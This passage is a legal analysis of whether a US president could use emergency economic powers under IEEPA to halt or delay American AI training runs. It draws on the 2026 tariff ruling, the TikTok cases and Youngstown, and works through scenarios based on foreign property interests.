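In earlier cases, the Court had applied the major questions doctrine, under which Congress must clearly authorize powers of vast importance. It used the doctrine to reject the cancellation of $430 billion in student loans, a vaccine mandate covering 84 million people and an attempt to move the country's electricity generation away from coal, even though the government had a plausible reading of a broadly worded statute in each case.

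The doctrine did not win a majority in the tariff case:

| Justices | The tariffs | The major questions doctrine |
|---|---|---|
| Roberts, Gorsuch, Barrett | Unlawful | It applies, and IEEPA does not clearly authorise tariffs |
| Kagan, Sotomayor, Jackson | Unlawful | Unnecessary, because ordinary interpretation gives the same answer |
| Kavanaugh, Thomas, Alito | Lawful | IEEPA is clear enough, and the doctrine should not apply to foreign affairs anyway |

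Only the parts of Roberts's opinion that a majority joined are binding, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs Imposed Under the International Emergency Economic Powers* (2026). His discussion of the major questions doctrine is not binding because no majority joined it.

Those pages still show how three justices would probably approach an AI halt. The government had argued that the doctrine should not apply to emergency statutes, because their purpose is to let presidents respond to unforeseen events. Roberts answered by quoting a 1952 opinion's warning that emergency powers "tend to kindle emergencies". He was troubled that a president could gain the tariff power just by declaring an emergency, which the government said no court could review, and that Congress could then stop him only with enough votes to override a veto. That objection applies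 to any use of IEEPA, including an AI halt.

Roberts was more cautious on foreign affairs. He accepted that presidents have some independent powers there and that Congress may give them wide discretion. But the Constitution gives the peacetime tariff power to Congress alone, so he saw no reason to presume that Congress had delegated it in vague language. He left open how far this reasoning applies to "other powers that implicate foreign affairs". The government could cite that open question to defend an order against AI models that threaten national security. The developer would reply that the power to regulate American industry also belongs to Congress, and that a president has no more inherent authority over a data centre in Iowa than over customs duties.

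### The dissent's exception for foreign affairs

Kavanaugh wrote that the Court had never before applied the major questions doctrine to a foreign affairs statute. The doctrine is partly meant to keep Congress from giving away too much of its lawmaking power, but the Court has long allowed Congress to delegate more freely in foreign affairs. The doctrine is also a guess about what Congress meant, and in foreign affairs Congress often means to give the president broad discretion because it cannot predict what other countries will do.

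Of his examples, the one that best supports an AI halt is *Hamdi v. Rumsfeld*, a 2004 case about an American citizen held by the military in the United States after taking up arms with the Taliban. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress had authorised "necessary and appropriate force" without mentioning detention. The Court held that the law clearly allowed detention because detaining enemy fighters is an ordinary part of war. General words in a security statute can therefore support a drastic act against an American inside the country. But wartime detention had been practised for centuries, while stopping an AI training run has no comparable history.

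In a footnote, Kavanaugh counted six justices who would not apply the major questions doctrine to foreign affairs: the three dissenters, and Kagan, Sotomayor and Jackson, who do not recognise the doctrine at all. The count is fair, but it does not give a president six votes, because those last three ruled against the tariffs in the same case without relying on the doctrine.

An AI halt would probably also fall outside his exception. He placed tariffs in foreign affairs partly because they regulate goods arriving from other countries, and pointed out that they "do not apply to goods produced in America". A ban on training in American data centres would apply to domestic production. The exception would more plausibly cover an order that stopped a developer from serving users in China, or one that stopped a single training run to keep a foreign state from stealing the result.

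Justice Clarence Thomas joined the dissent, but he could still vote to strike down a domestic halt, even if he thought IEEPA's words covered it. In a separate opinion, he argued that Congress may freely delegate power over foreign trade, since nobody has a natural right to import goods. But he thinks Congress may not delegate, even unambiguously, what he calls core legislative power, which is the power to make general rules that can deprive people of life, liberty or property. His examples include rules for trade among the states. A rule that forbade American companies to use their own chips, under threat of prison, looks much more like an exercise of that power than a tariff does, though Thomas might avoid the problem by treating the halt as a rule about foreign property.

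### An AI halt as a major question

The government's best argument is that the doctrine requires clear words and IEEPA has them, since Congress wrote both "prohibit" and "use". In deciding whether a power was too large to find in a statute, Kavanaugh considered four things. These were whether the power was new, how past administrations had read the statute, whether the action suited the official who took it, and whether the words were obscure. An AI halt would do reasonably well on the last two, because protecting the country from a foreign threat is plainly the president's job and section 1702 is IEEPA's central provision.

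Justice Neil Gorsuch, who applied the doctrine most strictly, also acknowledged that IEEPA allows "even 'greater restrictions' than tariffs", because it lets a president prevent imports altogether. A measure's severity does not obviously make the statute less clear if the measure uses a power the statute names.

The developer would do better on the other two factors. The rules described so far, from Kaspersky to bulk data, leave an American company free to train a model on its own with American technology, so a general halt would be new. Kavanaugh himself listed as a warning sign the use of an old statute to solve a problem it wasn't written for. Congress wrote IEEPA in 1977 to control foreign property, and in ordering a halt the government would be using it to decide whether American companies may develop a technology.

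A halt across the whole industry would almost certainly be important enough to trigger the major questions doctrine. The earlier major cases Roberts listed include one over an eviction ban that involved nearly $50 billion. A 30-day order stopping one company's training run would be a closer call, since it might cost much less and look more like an ordinary freeze. That would give a president worried about the doctrine a reason to start with a narrow order.

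The clear verb "prohibit" does not answer the developer's main objection, which concerns the words "any interest". The legality of a domestic halt depends on how broadly those words are read. Under the broad reading, a foreign pension fund's few shares would let the president close down the research of a company that is American in every other respect. The Court often says that Congress does not "hide elephants" in "mouseholes", and this reading would derive control over American industry from a minor shareholding. The three justices who apply the doctrine could accept that "prohibit" means prohibit and still refuse to read "any interest" that widely. Justice Amy Coney Barrett expects Congress to make "big-time policy calls" itself, although she does not require it to name a power precisely.

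This seems the stronger side of the argument when the order is a general halt. The doctrine would probably matter less for an order about chips owned by a foreign company, because nobody would need to interpret the foreign-interest requirement broadly.

### Should judges defer when the target is the domestic economy?

Before the tariff ruling, law professors Curtis Bradley and Jack Goldsmith had argued that courts should defer to the president. They noted that presidents had used IEEPA and its predecessor in important ways for about a century, and said courts should expect Congress to write such laws "with a broad brush". Kavanaugh relied heavily on their argument.

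*Major Questions Doctrine, Foreign Affairs, and the New Economic Statecraft*, a 2026 Harvard Law Review note, accepts much of that history but distinguishes older uses of economic powers from recent ones. Presidents traditionally used these powers against foreigners in a particular crisis, as when Carter froze Iran's assets to free the hostages. In recent years they have used the same statutes to reshape the American economy. The note's examples include the 2025 tariffs and, under a different statute, President Biden's decision to block a Japanese company's $14.9 billion purchase of U.S. Steel. The note argues that judges should apply the major questions doctrine to the newer uses and stop giving presidents special deference merely because they mention national security.

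Courts defer to the executive in foreign affairs because it has expertise, can keep secrets and can act fast. Part of the argument is that these reasons apply less to rebuilding an industry, which takes years and needs little secrecy. On expertise, the note reports that Biden sided with his political advisers in the steel case over his national security adviser and his secretaries of state and defense.

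The other part is historical. When Congress let presidents protect American industry through trade law, it usually set narrow conditions. For example, a 1974 provision caps emergency import surcharges at 15%. Congress gave presidents broader powers mainly for war, diplomacy and negotiation.

An AI halt doesn't fit neatly into either of the note's categories. It would reshape a large part of the domestic economy, which favours applying the doctrine, but it might also respond to a sudden danger that only officials with classified information understood. If intelligence agencies learned that a foreign state was about to steal a model, speed and secrecy would matter at least as much as they did in the hostage crisis. The note's case against deference would be weaker for a short order in those circumstances than for a permanent licensing system. However, the need for speed is a reason to want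 the president to have this power, not evidence that Congress gave it to him.

### TikTok and WeChat

Courts have reviewed one attempt to use IEEPA to take software away from millions of Americans. In August 2020 Trump signed orders against two Chinese-owned apps, ByteDance's video app TikTok and Tencent's messaging and payment app WeChat. He relied on the emergency over foreign technology that he had declared in Order 13873.

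In September the Commerce Department announced what the orders would prohibit. American app stores would have to stop offering the apps and their updates. American companies could not host the apps' data, speed up their delivery or carry their traffic under special arrangements, though for TikTok most of those bans would not start until November. The bans applied to businesses, not to people using an app already on their phones. So the orders bound companies such as Apple and Google, which nobody had accused of wrongdoing, because of their dealings with a Chinese supplier.

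The bans never took effect, because three federal judges blocked them:

| Case | Who sued | Why the judge blocked the ban |
|---|---|---|
| *U.S. WeChat Users Alliance v. Trump*, California, September 2020 | People who used WeChat | Serious questions under the First Amendment, which protects free speech |
| *TikTok v. Trump*, Washington, September and December 2020 | TikTok and ByteDance | The bans probably exceeded IEEPA, and Commerce probably failed to consider milder measures |
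| *Marland v. Trump*, Pennsylvania, October 2020 | Three people who made TikTok videos | The bans probably exceeded IEEPA |

In the California case, Judge Laurel Beeler found that many Chinese Americans had no real substitute for WeChat, so closing it would cut off their speech. She accepted that the government had serious concerns about China but saw little evidence that a near-total ban was a suitable response.

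Both TikTok rulings relied on IEEPA's exemption for informational materials. The government said it was regulating business contracts, not videos. Judge Carl Nichols in Washington and Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Pennsylvania disagreed, because the exemption bars a president from regulating the exchange of such material even "indirectly", and the bans would obviously stop people from exchanging videos. Nichols also relied on a separate exemption for personal communications that transfer nothing of value.

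A developer could use this reasoning against an order to stop offering a chatbot to foreigners, if a court accepted that the chatbot's answers were informational material. The Justice Department's later view that the exemption covers only expressive material would not fully rebut the TikTok rulings, because an order not to host an app is also a technical restriction. The rulings help much less against an order to stop training, because a company that processes data on its own servers has not yet sent information to anyone.

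The judges wrote little about the foreign interest in property, which was plain because ByteDance and Tencent were foreign owners with contracts in the United States. All three judges were also deciding only whether to block the bans while the lawsuits continued, which requires a prediction about who will win, not a final judgment. No appeals court decided whether they were right. Biden revoked Trump's orders in June 2021 through Order 14034, which also gave Commerce its factors for reviewing apps, and the government dropped its appeals.

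### Congress writes its own TikTok law

In April 2024 Congress passed the Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act, in the same package as its law on data brokers. The Act names TikTok and ByteDance. It bars app stores and hosting companies from distributing or maintaining TikTok in the United States unless ByteDance sells it, and lets the president add other apps that a foreign adversary controls.

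The Act placed much the same restriction on much the same American companies, but the Supreme Court upheld it unanimously in *TikTok v. Garland* on 17 January 2025. The justices assumed that the First Amendment applied and found that the Act satisfied it. They accepted Congress's concern that China could use its control over ByteDance to collect data on TikTok's 170 million American users, and they emphasised that their ruling was narrow.

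The comparison weakens the case for using IEEPA against popular software. IEEPA's exemptions were an obstacle to the 2020 orders but could not limit a later Act of Congress. Because the Act named its target and the conduct it prohibited, no judge had to ask whether Congress had meant to allow the ban.

A government lawyer could fairly reply that this Act, like the COINS Act, does not prove that the earlier orders were unlawful. The exemption that defeated those orders also may not protect an AI training run. But *TikTok v. Garland* gives little direct support to an order to halt AI development, because the case concerned a hostile government's control over a product, and an American developer's model has no such owner.

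### Presidents with and without Congress

If IEEPA does not authorise an AI halt, a president might claim the power directly from the Constitution. The obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952). When steelworkers were about to strike during the Korean War, President Truman feared that the army would run short of weapons and ordered his Secretary of Commerce to take over most of the country's steel mills. No statute allowed it, and in 1947 Congress had considered and rejected a power to seize factories in labour disputes. The Supreme Court ruled against Truman 6–3.

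Justice Robert Jackson's opinion in the case became more influential than the majority's. He wrote that a president's power is greatest when Congress has authorised the act, uncertain when Congress has been silent, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. The warning about emergencies that Roberts quoted in 2026 comes from the same opinion.

Truman's case was in some ways stronger than a president's case for an AI halt would be, because the country was fighting abroad and the army needed the steel. But he seized the mills, while a halt would leave a developer with its chips and forbid only one use of them. That difference probably would not save the order, because Jackson's question is where the president gets the authority, and a ban on private conduct needs authority as much as a seizure does. The developer could also argue that the 1977 reform shows that Congress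 opposed emergency control of domestic business. The Sanders bill's failure to advance since September would be weaker evidence, since most bills die without being rejected.

*Dames & Moore v. Regan* (1981) shows how Congress can support a president's action without expressly authorizing it. To free the hostages in Iran, the United States had agreed to end Americans' lawsuits against Iran in US courts and send the claims to an international tribunal. The Supreme Court held that IEEPA's text let the president cancel the claimants' legal holds on Iranian assets but did not let him suspend the lawsuits themselves. It upheld the suspension anyway because presidents had long settled Americans' claims against foreign governments, with at least ten such agreements since 1952, and Congress had accepted the practice and passed a law in 1949 to help carry it out.

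A government lawyer would cite this case because the Court allowed a president to do something to Americans that IEEPA did not specifically authorise. But the result depended on the history, and no comparable history exists for stopping American research. The 1981 Court repeatedly said its decision was narrow, and the Court in 2026 called it "exceedingly narrow" when Trump's lawyers cited it to defend the tariffs.

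### The three newer rules in court

Unlike the tariffs, the ICTS, outbound investment and bulk data rules prohibit or restrict transactions and raise no revenue, so the holding in *Learning Resources* does not directly undermine them. However, it does not establish that they are valid.

The TikTok cases are closely related to the ICTS program because the two 2020 orders relied on the same national emergency. But Commerce was acting under those orders, not the program's own procedures, which took effect only in 2021. The Kaspersky ban and the first outbound investment penalty were decisions by government departments, and the Illinois ruling on Index Exchange only let a private lawsuit continue. None of these is a judgment that IEEPA authorises the rule in question, and a rule that no court has tested shows how the government has used the statute, not whether the statute permits that use.

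Companies may leave a rule unchallenged for years more because lawsuits are expensive than because they think the statute authorizes it. Tariffs cost importers across the country money, and small businesses and a dozen states were willing to sue. The newer rules affect far fewer companies, and many of those can drop a Chinese supplier or apply for a licence for less than it would cost to fight the government. A large AI developer ordered to stop training would have much more to gain from suing.

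Practice can still count as evidence of what a statute means. The Court treated the lack of any earlier IEEPA tariff as strong evidence that the power did not exist, and it used presidents' past actions under the statute to interpret the other verbs. But practice carries most weight when it is old and consistent, as it was with the claims settlements in *Dames & Moore*, and the investment and data rules took effect only in 2025. Even if a judge gave all three rules full weight, they would support only a power over transactions with particular foreign parties, because that is the power the departments have used.

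## Could the same power stop an American training run

The argument that IEEPA would let a president halt AI development has four premises:

1. IEEPA lets a president forbid American companies to use or deal in certain property during a declared emergency.
2. Property qualifies if a foreigner has any interest in it, however small.
3. Every company that trains the most advanced AI systems uses some property in which a foreigner has an interest.
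4. If a foreigner has an interest in some of the property that a company uses for an activity, the president may forbid the whole activity.

If all four are true, a president could forbid American companies to train advanced systems.

The first premise is safe. The second is a fair reading of the words "any interest", but it leaves out two requirements, that the threat come largely from abroad and that the order deal with that threat. For the sake of argument, we can assume the president has met both.

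The third premise is almost certainly true, because large developers rent buildings, raise money and sell subscriptions all over the world. Even a developer that did none of this abroad would probably use open-source software, some of it written by foreign programmers who still own the copyright in their code. But the premise establishes only that a foreigner has an interest in something the developer uses, such as a software library or an office lease. The fourth premise has to connect that interest to the training run.

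### From one piece of property to the whole activity

The best case for the fourth premise starts with the text of IEEPA, which covers "transactions involving" property with a foreign interest as well as its "use". A training run is a single operation in which thousands of chips work on the same model and constantly exchange results. If a Japanese company owned a tenth of the chips, a government lawyer could argue that the run as a whole involved Japanese property. The lawyer could add that the property clause lacks the words "to the extent that", which limit the banking clause.

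Sanctions already work this way for a single asset. If a sanctioned man owns a tenth of a yacht, a freeze on his property would normally cover the whole yacht, even if Americans own the rest.

If the president could ban only the Japanese chips, the order would also achieve very little in practice, because the developer would replace them and carry on.

The yacht comparison fits poorly because a yacht is one thing, which the sanctioned man partly owns, while a training run is an activity that nobody owns. A company uses many separate things in a run, and the clause does not extend from the Japanese chips to the American chips in the next rack. The phrase "transactions involving" may not help, because a company that uses its own computers is not obviously transacting with anyone. Even if the run were a transaction, it would stop involving Japanese property once the developer unplugged the Japanese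 chips.

One test of an order is whether it would still forbid the run if the developer replaced the foreign property with identical American property. If it would, the order is regulating something other than the foreign property. The fourth premise has to justify an order of this kind.

The same reasoning would justify many other orders. If a bakery in Vermont leased one of its ovens from an Italian company, a president who had declared a suitable emergency could forbid it to bake any bread, even in the ovens it owns. Almost every business in the country has a similar foreign link.

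The practical argument is right that a president must be able to prevent sham transfers, in which an American secretly holds the chips for the Japanese company. A genuine replacement leaves no foreign interest, so it resolves any worry about what the Japanese company might do. If the danger is just as great afterwards, it did not come from that company's interest in the chips.

The fourth premise therefore seems false as a general rule, but in some cases the president would not need it. If a foreign bank had a mortgage on every chip in a cluster, or a foreign partner owned half the model, the foreign interest would cover everything important in the run, and a ban on using that property would stop the run directly.

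### Six cases

The table takes an American-owned developer in Minnesota and gives it one foreign link at a time. In the last row it has none.

| The case | The property | The foreigner's interest | What a president could ban | How the developer could remove the link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips made in Taiwan that the developer has bought outright | The chips | Usually none after the sale | New purchases from the manufacturer | Pay any balance and end any service contract |
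| A data centre leased from a Canadian company | The building, and perhaps the chips in it | Ownership | Using the building and paying the rent | Move out |
| A Norwegian fund with 3% of the shares | The shares | Ownership of the shares; disputed for the chips | Sales of the shares, dividends and votes | Buy the fund out |
| Foreign engineers | Their employment contracts | Their rights under the contracts | Employing them | Give their work to Americans |
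| Foreign customers | Their subscriptions and payments | Their right to the service | Serving them | Stop selling to foreigners |
| Internal use of a finished model, with none of these links | The weights and the chips | None | Nothing under the property clause | There is no link to remove |

The Taiwanese chips may be only a weak link to a foreign company, because the developer may have bought them from an American chip designer that had already paid the manufacturer. The manufacturer would then never have had a contract with the developer. If a foreign company still supplies updates for the chips, a president could stop the updates, but the chips would probably keep working without them for a long time.

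The leased data centre gives the president the most direct control over training, though much depends on who owns the chips. If the Canadian landlord owns them, the developer loses the use of them as soon as the order takes effect. If the developer owns the chips and rents only the space, electricity and cooling, it can move them to an American building, which might take months. It would need to be up to date with its rent, because a landlord who is owed money may have a claim on the tenant's equipment. The developer could also try to buy the building, but the president could forbid the purchase because it would also be a transaction in foreign property.

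The same problem is worse in the case of the Norwegian fund, because the developer can't buy the fund out if the president freezes the fund's shares. If a 3% shareholding also gave the fund an interest in the developer's chips, the president could forbid the developer to use the chips and forbid the fund to sell its shares, and the developer would have no way to remove the fund's interest. A publicly traded company would have trouble removing foreign interests even without a freeze, because after it bought out one foreign shareholder, another could buy shares the next morning.

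If shareholders had such an interest, a president could take control of nearly any listed American company by forbidding one foreign shareholder to sell, which is a good reason to doubt that they do. The Commerce Department has used its power in the opposite way, letting Chinese software stay in cars if a non-Chinese company took ownership of it.

A president could arguably bar foreign engineers from an American training run, even if they are permanent residents. Most of the newer rules treat permanent residents as U.S. persons, but IEEPA itself refers to any "national" of a foreign country, which includes a Canadian with a green card. In the short run, American staff could keep the training going unless an excluded engineer was the only person who knew how to fix some part of the system. Rozenshtein warns that in the long run, a ban on giving foreign staff access to weights would make it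 very difficult for American developers to recruit the foreign talent they depend on. That would slow research down, but research by Americans would remain legal.

A president could stop a developer from performing most contracts with foreign customers, unless the exemption for informational materials protects a model's answers. If the developer can't tell foreign customers from American ones, Americans can lose access too, as happened after the June 2026 order to Anthropic. Two of the country's most capable models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). But an order restricting subscriptions would not cover training.

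A training run could be directly exposed to an order if a foreign customer will own the model. Suppose a Korean carmaker pays the developer to train such a model. The carmaker has an interest in the model itself, so a president could forbid the developer to train it. But the developer could then cancel the contract and train a similar model for its own use.

In the last case, the developer's American staff use a finished model on the developer's own machines. A determined lawyer would look for smaller foreign interests. A programmer in Finland who wrote part of the open-source software has an interest in her code, so the president might be able to forbid the developer to use the software until someone had rewritten her part. A French novelist whose books are in the training data might have a claim against the developer for damages. But a claim for money does not ordinarily give the claimant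 a share in the debtor's property, so it would be a stretch to say the novelist has an interest in the weights.

A government that feared losing control of an AI system might most want to intervene in the developer's internal use of it, because the system could be dangerous before the developer sold it to anyone. But IEEPA gives the president the least authority over internal use.

### A 100-day run that loses some of its chips

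Cutting a foreign link takes time, and a president may find the delay useful even if a permanent halt is not available. The length of the delay depends on how much of the run uses foreign property.

Suppose the Minnesota developer plans to train a model on 10,000 chips for 100 days, and a Canadian company owns the facility that houses 3,000 of those chips. If the president forbids the developer to use the facility from the first day, the run would take about 143 days on the remaining 7,000 chips (10,000 × 100 ÷ 7,000). The order would delay the model by about six weeks.

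If the order removes a share *s* of the chips on the first day, the run takes 100 / (1 − *s*) days:

| Share of the chips removed | Length of the run |
|---|---|
| 10% | 111 days |
| 30% | 143 days |
| 50% | 200 days |
| 90% | 1,000 days |
| 100% | The run stops |

This assumes that speed is proportional to the number of chips, which is only roughly true. Chips spend part of their time exchanging data, so removing 30% of them might slow the run by a little less than 30%. But a very large model may not fit in the memory of a few chips, so the developer might have to stop well before losing all of them. If the only saved copy of the half-trained model was in the Canadian building, the developer could lose the work as well as the chips.

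A later order delays the run less. If it arrives on day 60, the developer has 400,000 chip-days left, which take 57 days on 7,000 chips, so the run finishes on day 117. The developer can also shorten the delay by replacing the chips. If the order comes on the first day and the developer finds 3,000 American-owned chips a month later, it loses 90,000 chip-days, or nine days' work at full speed.

When the share is 100%, the developer cannot continue the run until it finds another data centre. If that takes a month, the model is a month late. If every American-owned data centre is full for two years, the order in practice halts the run for two years, although the developer is free to restart as soon as it finds chips.

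IEEPA could come close to halting AI development at a company that trained all its models in a foreign-owned building. But a competitor that owned its building could keep training, however dangerous its model, because the power would depend on the landlord being foreign. Other developers would presumably avoid foreign landlords after seeing the first order.

The order's legal basis would be about as strong at 100% as at 30%, because the Canadian company owns the property in both cases. The government would still have to explain how the Canadian company was connected to the declared threat. That would be easy if the landlord was passing secrets to a hostile state. But if the government's only aim was to slow the developer down, the developer could argue that the landlord's nationality was a pretext.

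### Stopping new chips or switching off old ones

A president could also try to slow AI development by banning imports of AI chips. This is easier to defend than an order to stop training, because even the justices who ruled against Trump's tariffs accepted that IEEPA lets a president block imports.

The foreign interest is usually clear as well, since the Taiwanese manufacturer owns the chips until it sells them. A small gap arises if an American chip designer pays for the chips before they leave Taiwan, because foreigners might then have no interest in them by the time they reach the border. The president could close that gap by forbidding the designer to buy them. He could also forbid the purchase if the manufacturer made the chips in its own Arizona factory and nothing had to be imported.

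But an import ban would not affect the 10,000 chips that the Minnesota developer already has, so its run would still finish in 100 days. The ban would affect the next model. If that model needed four times as much computation, the developer might have planned to train it on 40,000 chips in another 100 days. With its old chips it would need 400 days, unless it could rent more chips or buy them second-hand from another American company. The ban would have more effect with each generation of models, as the old chips broke down or became too slow to be worth running.

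A general ban would also hurt American companies that have nothing to do with advanced AI. It could make some foreign threats worse, because the manufacturer would probably sell the chips to other buyers. If the president had declared the emergency over the progress of foreign AI laboratories, it would be hard to justify a ban that left more chips for those laboratories to buy.

An order to switch off chips already in use would work within hours, but would have a much weaker legal basis if American companies own the chips outright. The president's power over a chip is clearest before an American buys it, when nobody in the United States can yet use it for training.

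The president could use the import power more cleverly by banning imports of advanced chips in general but licensing them for buyers who promised not to use them in training runs above a certain size. Since violating a licence is unlawful under IEEPA, the promise might still bind the buyer years later, when the manufacturer no longer had any interest in the chips. As developers replaced their hardware, the government would gradually gain control of most of the chips in the country.

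The government would defend a condition on how the buyer uses imported chips by arguing that if the president may ban the purchase entirely, he may allow it on conditions. The Supreme Court rejected a similar argument for tariffs, but a condition on use, unlike a tariff, raises no money. The developer would reply that the government was using a foreign interest that existed only briefly, at the port, to regulate what an American company did in its own building for years afterwards. It could also argue that the condition did not deal with the declared foreign threat.

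This seems to be the most promising way to use IEEPA to control American training runs, and a court could plausibly rule for or against it. It would do little in a sudden emergency, because developers would still have all their existing chips, free of any conditions.

### Who has proposed using IEEPA

Bullock, Van Arsdale and colleagues (2024) at the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research organisation, wrote the most detailed survey of the government's options, *Existing authorities for oversight of frontier AI models*. They asked whether, without a new law, the government could track and license AI chips and the creation and release of advanced models. Their short answer was "no", but they ranked the laws that might achieve part of this, placing IEEPA among the more promising, behind the Defense Production Act and export controls.

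Researchers have suggested that IEEPA could support a "partial licensing regime", in which American laboratories would have to undergo safety evaluations before selling subscriptions abroad, and foreign companies would have to follow safety measures before selling their models in the United States. They warned that it was unclear whether IEEPA's exemption for informational materials would interfere with such a regime.

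This proposal applies only to developers with foreign customers, so a developer that sold only to Americans could ignore it. Giving up foreign sales would be expensive for a large company, and many developers would probably accept the evaluations. But passing them would be a condition only of selling abroad, so a developer that failed one could still train its next model.

In their summary table, Bullock and colleagues also list IEEPA as potentially relevant to licensing the "creation" of AI systems, which sounds closer to a halt. But in their discussion they give no example of an American company that would need a licence to train. Of the uses of IEEPA they describe, the proposed rule on foreign customers of cloud companies comes closest to training. They say they deliberately included doubtful laws, some of which would face serious legal challenges, so a place on their list is not an endorsement.

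Their ideas for more direct control of domestic development rely on other statutes. Under the Defense Production Act, the government might order companies that failed to meet safety requirements to give other work priority over potentially dangerous models. They call this "unprecedentedly aggressive" and unlikely. They also discuss a section of the Communications Act of 1934 that lets the president shut down certain devices that emit radio signals if there is a war or national emergency. Its definition might cover many of the computers that run AI systems, but no president had used the section, and data centres that communicate through optical fibre might fall outside it. Neither law would require the president to find a foreign interest in the developer's property.

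Other lawyers have rejected IEEPA more firmly. In May 2026 the Trump administration was considering a system for reviewing advanced models before release. *Kicking the Tires* (Ball and Frazier 2026) says that using IEEPA or the Communications Act to impose such a review on American companies would require "stretched interpretations" that courts would probably not accept. The article dismisses both laws in a few lines without analyzing the property clause, so it is more useful as evidence of what informed lawyers think than as a legal argument. Still, a compulsory review is milder than a halt, so Ball and Frazier seem very unlikely to accept a ban on training under the same statute.

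Ball and Frazier recommended voluntary testing instead, and Trump's order in June created a voluntary system. The administration may have avoided compulsion because it disliked it as policy, rather than because it agreed with them about the law. Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026) reports that the administration nearly issued the order in May but withdrew it over concerns that it would hold back innovation, and then cut the government's early-access period from 90 days to 30.

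*Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) concludes that no agency has the authority to run a licensing system for advanced models, so Congress would have to grant it. This counts against using IEEPA for a permanent licensing system. The conclusion is less helpful for deciding whether a president could order a short halt during an emergency, since emergency laws exist partly to let presidents do what agencies normally can't.

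Some recent proposals concern outside threats to American AI companies. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington must treat the security of the leading laboratories as a national security responsibility rather than a private business decision. A president who used IEEPA for this purpose could establish a foreign threat much more easily than one who ordered a halt, because foreign spies are the obvious danger. But the property clause would cause the same difficulty, because an order to install better locks on servers that a developer owns outright would require a foreign interest in those servers, just as an order to turn them off would.

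In an earlier article, *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that existing law can stop American firms from selling AI training data to Chinese laboratories. If the government used IEEPA for this, the foreign interest would be as easy to find as it is under the bulk data rule. But the firms could still sell the same data to a laboratory in California, which could train on it.
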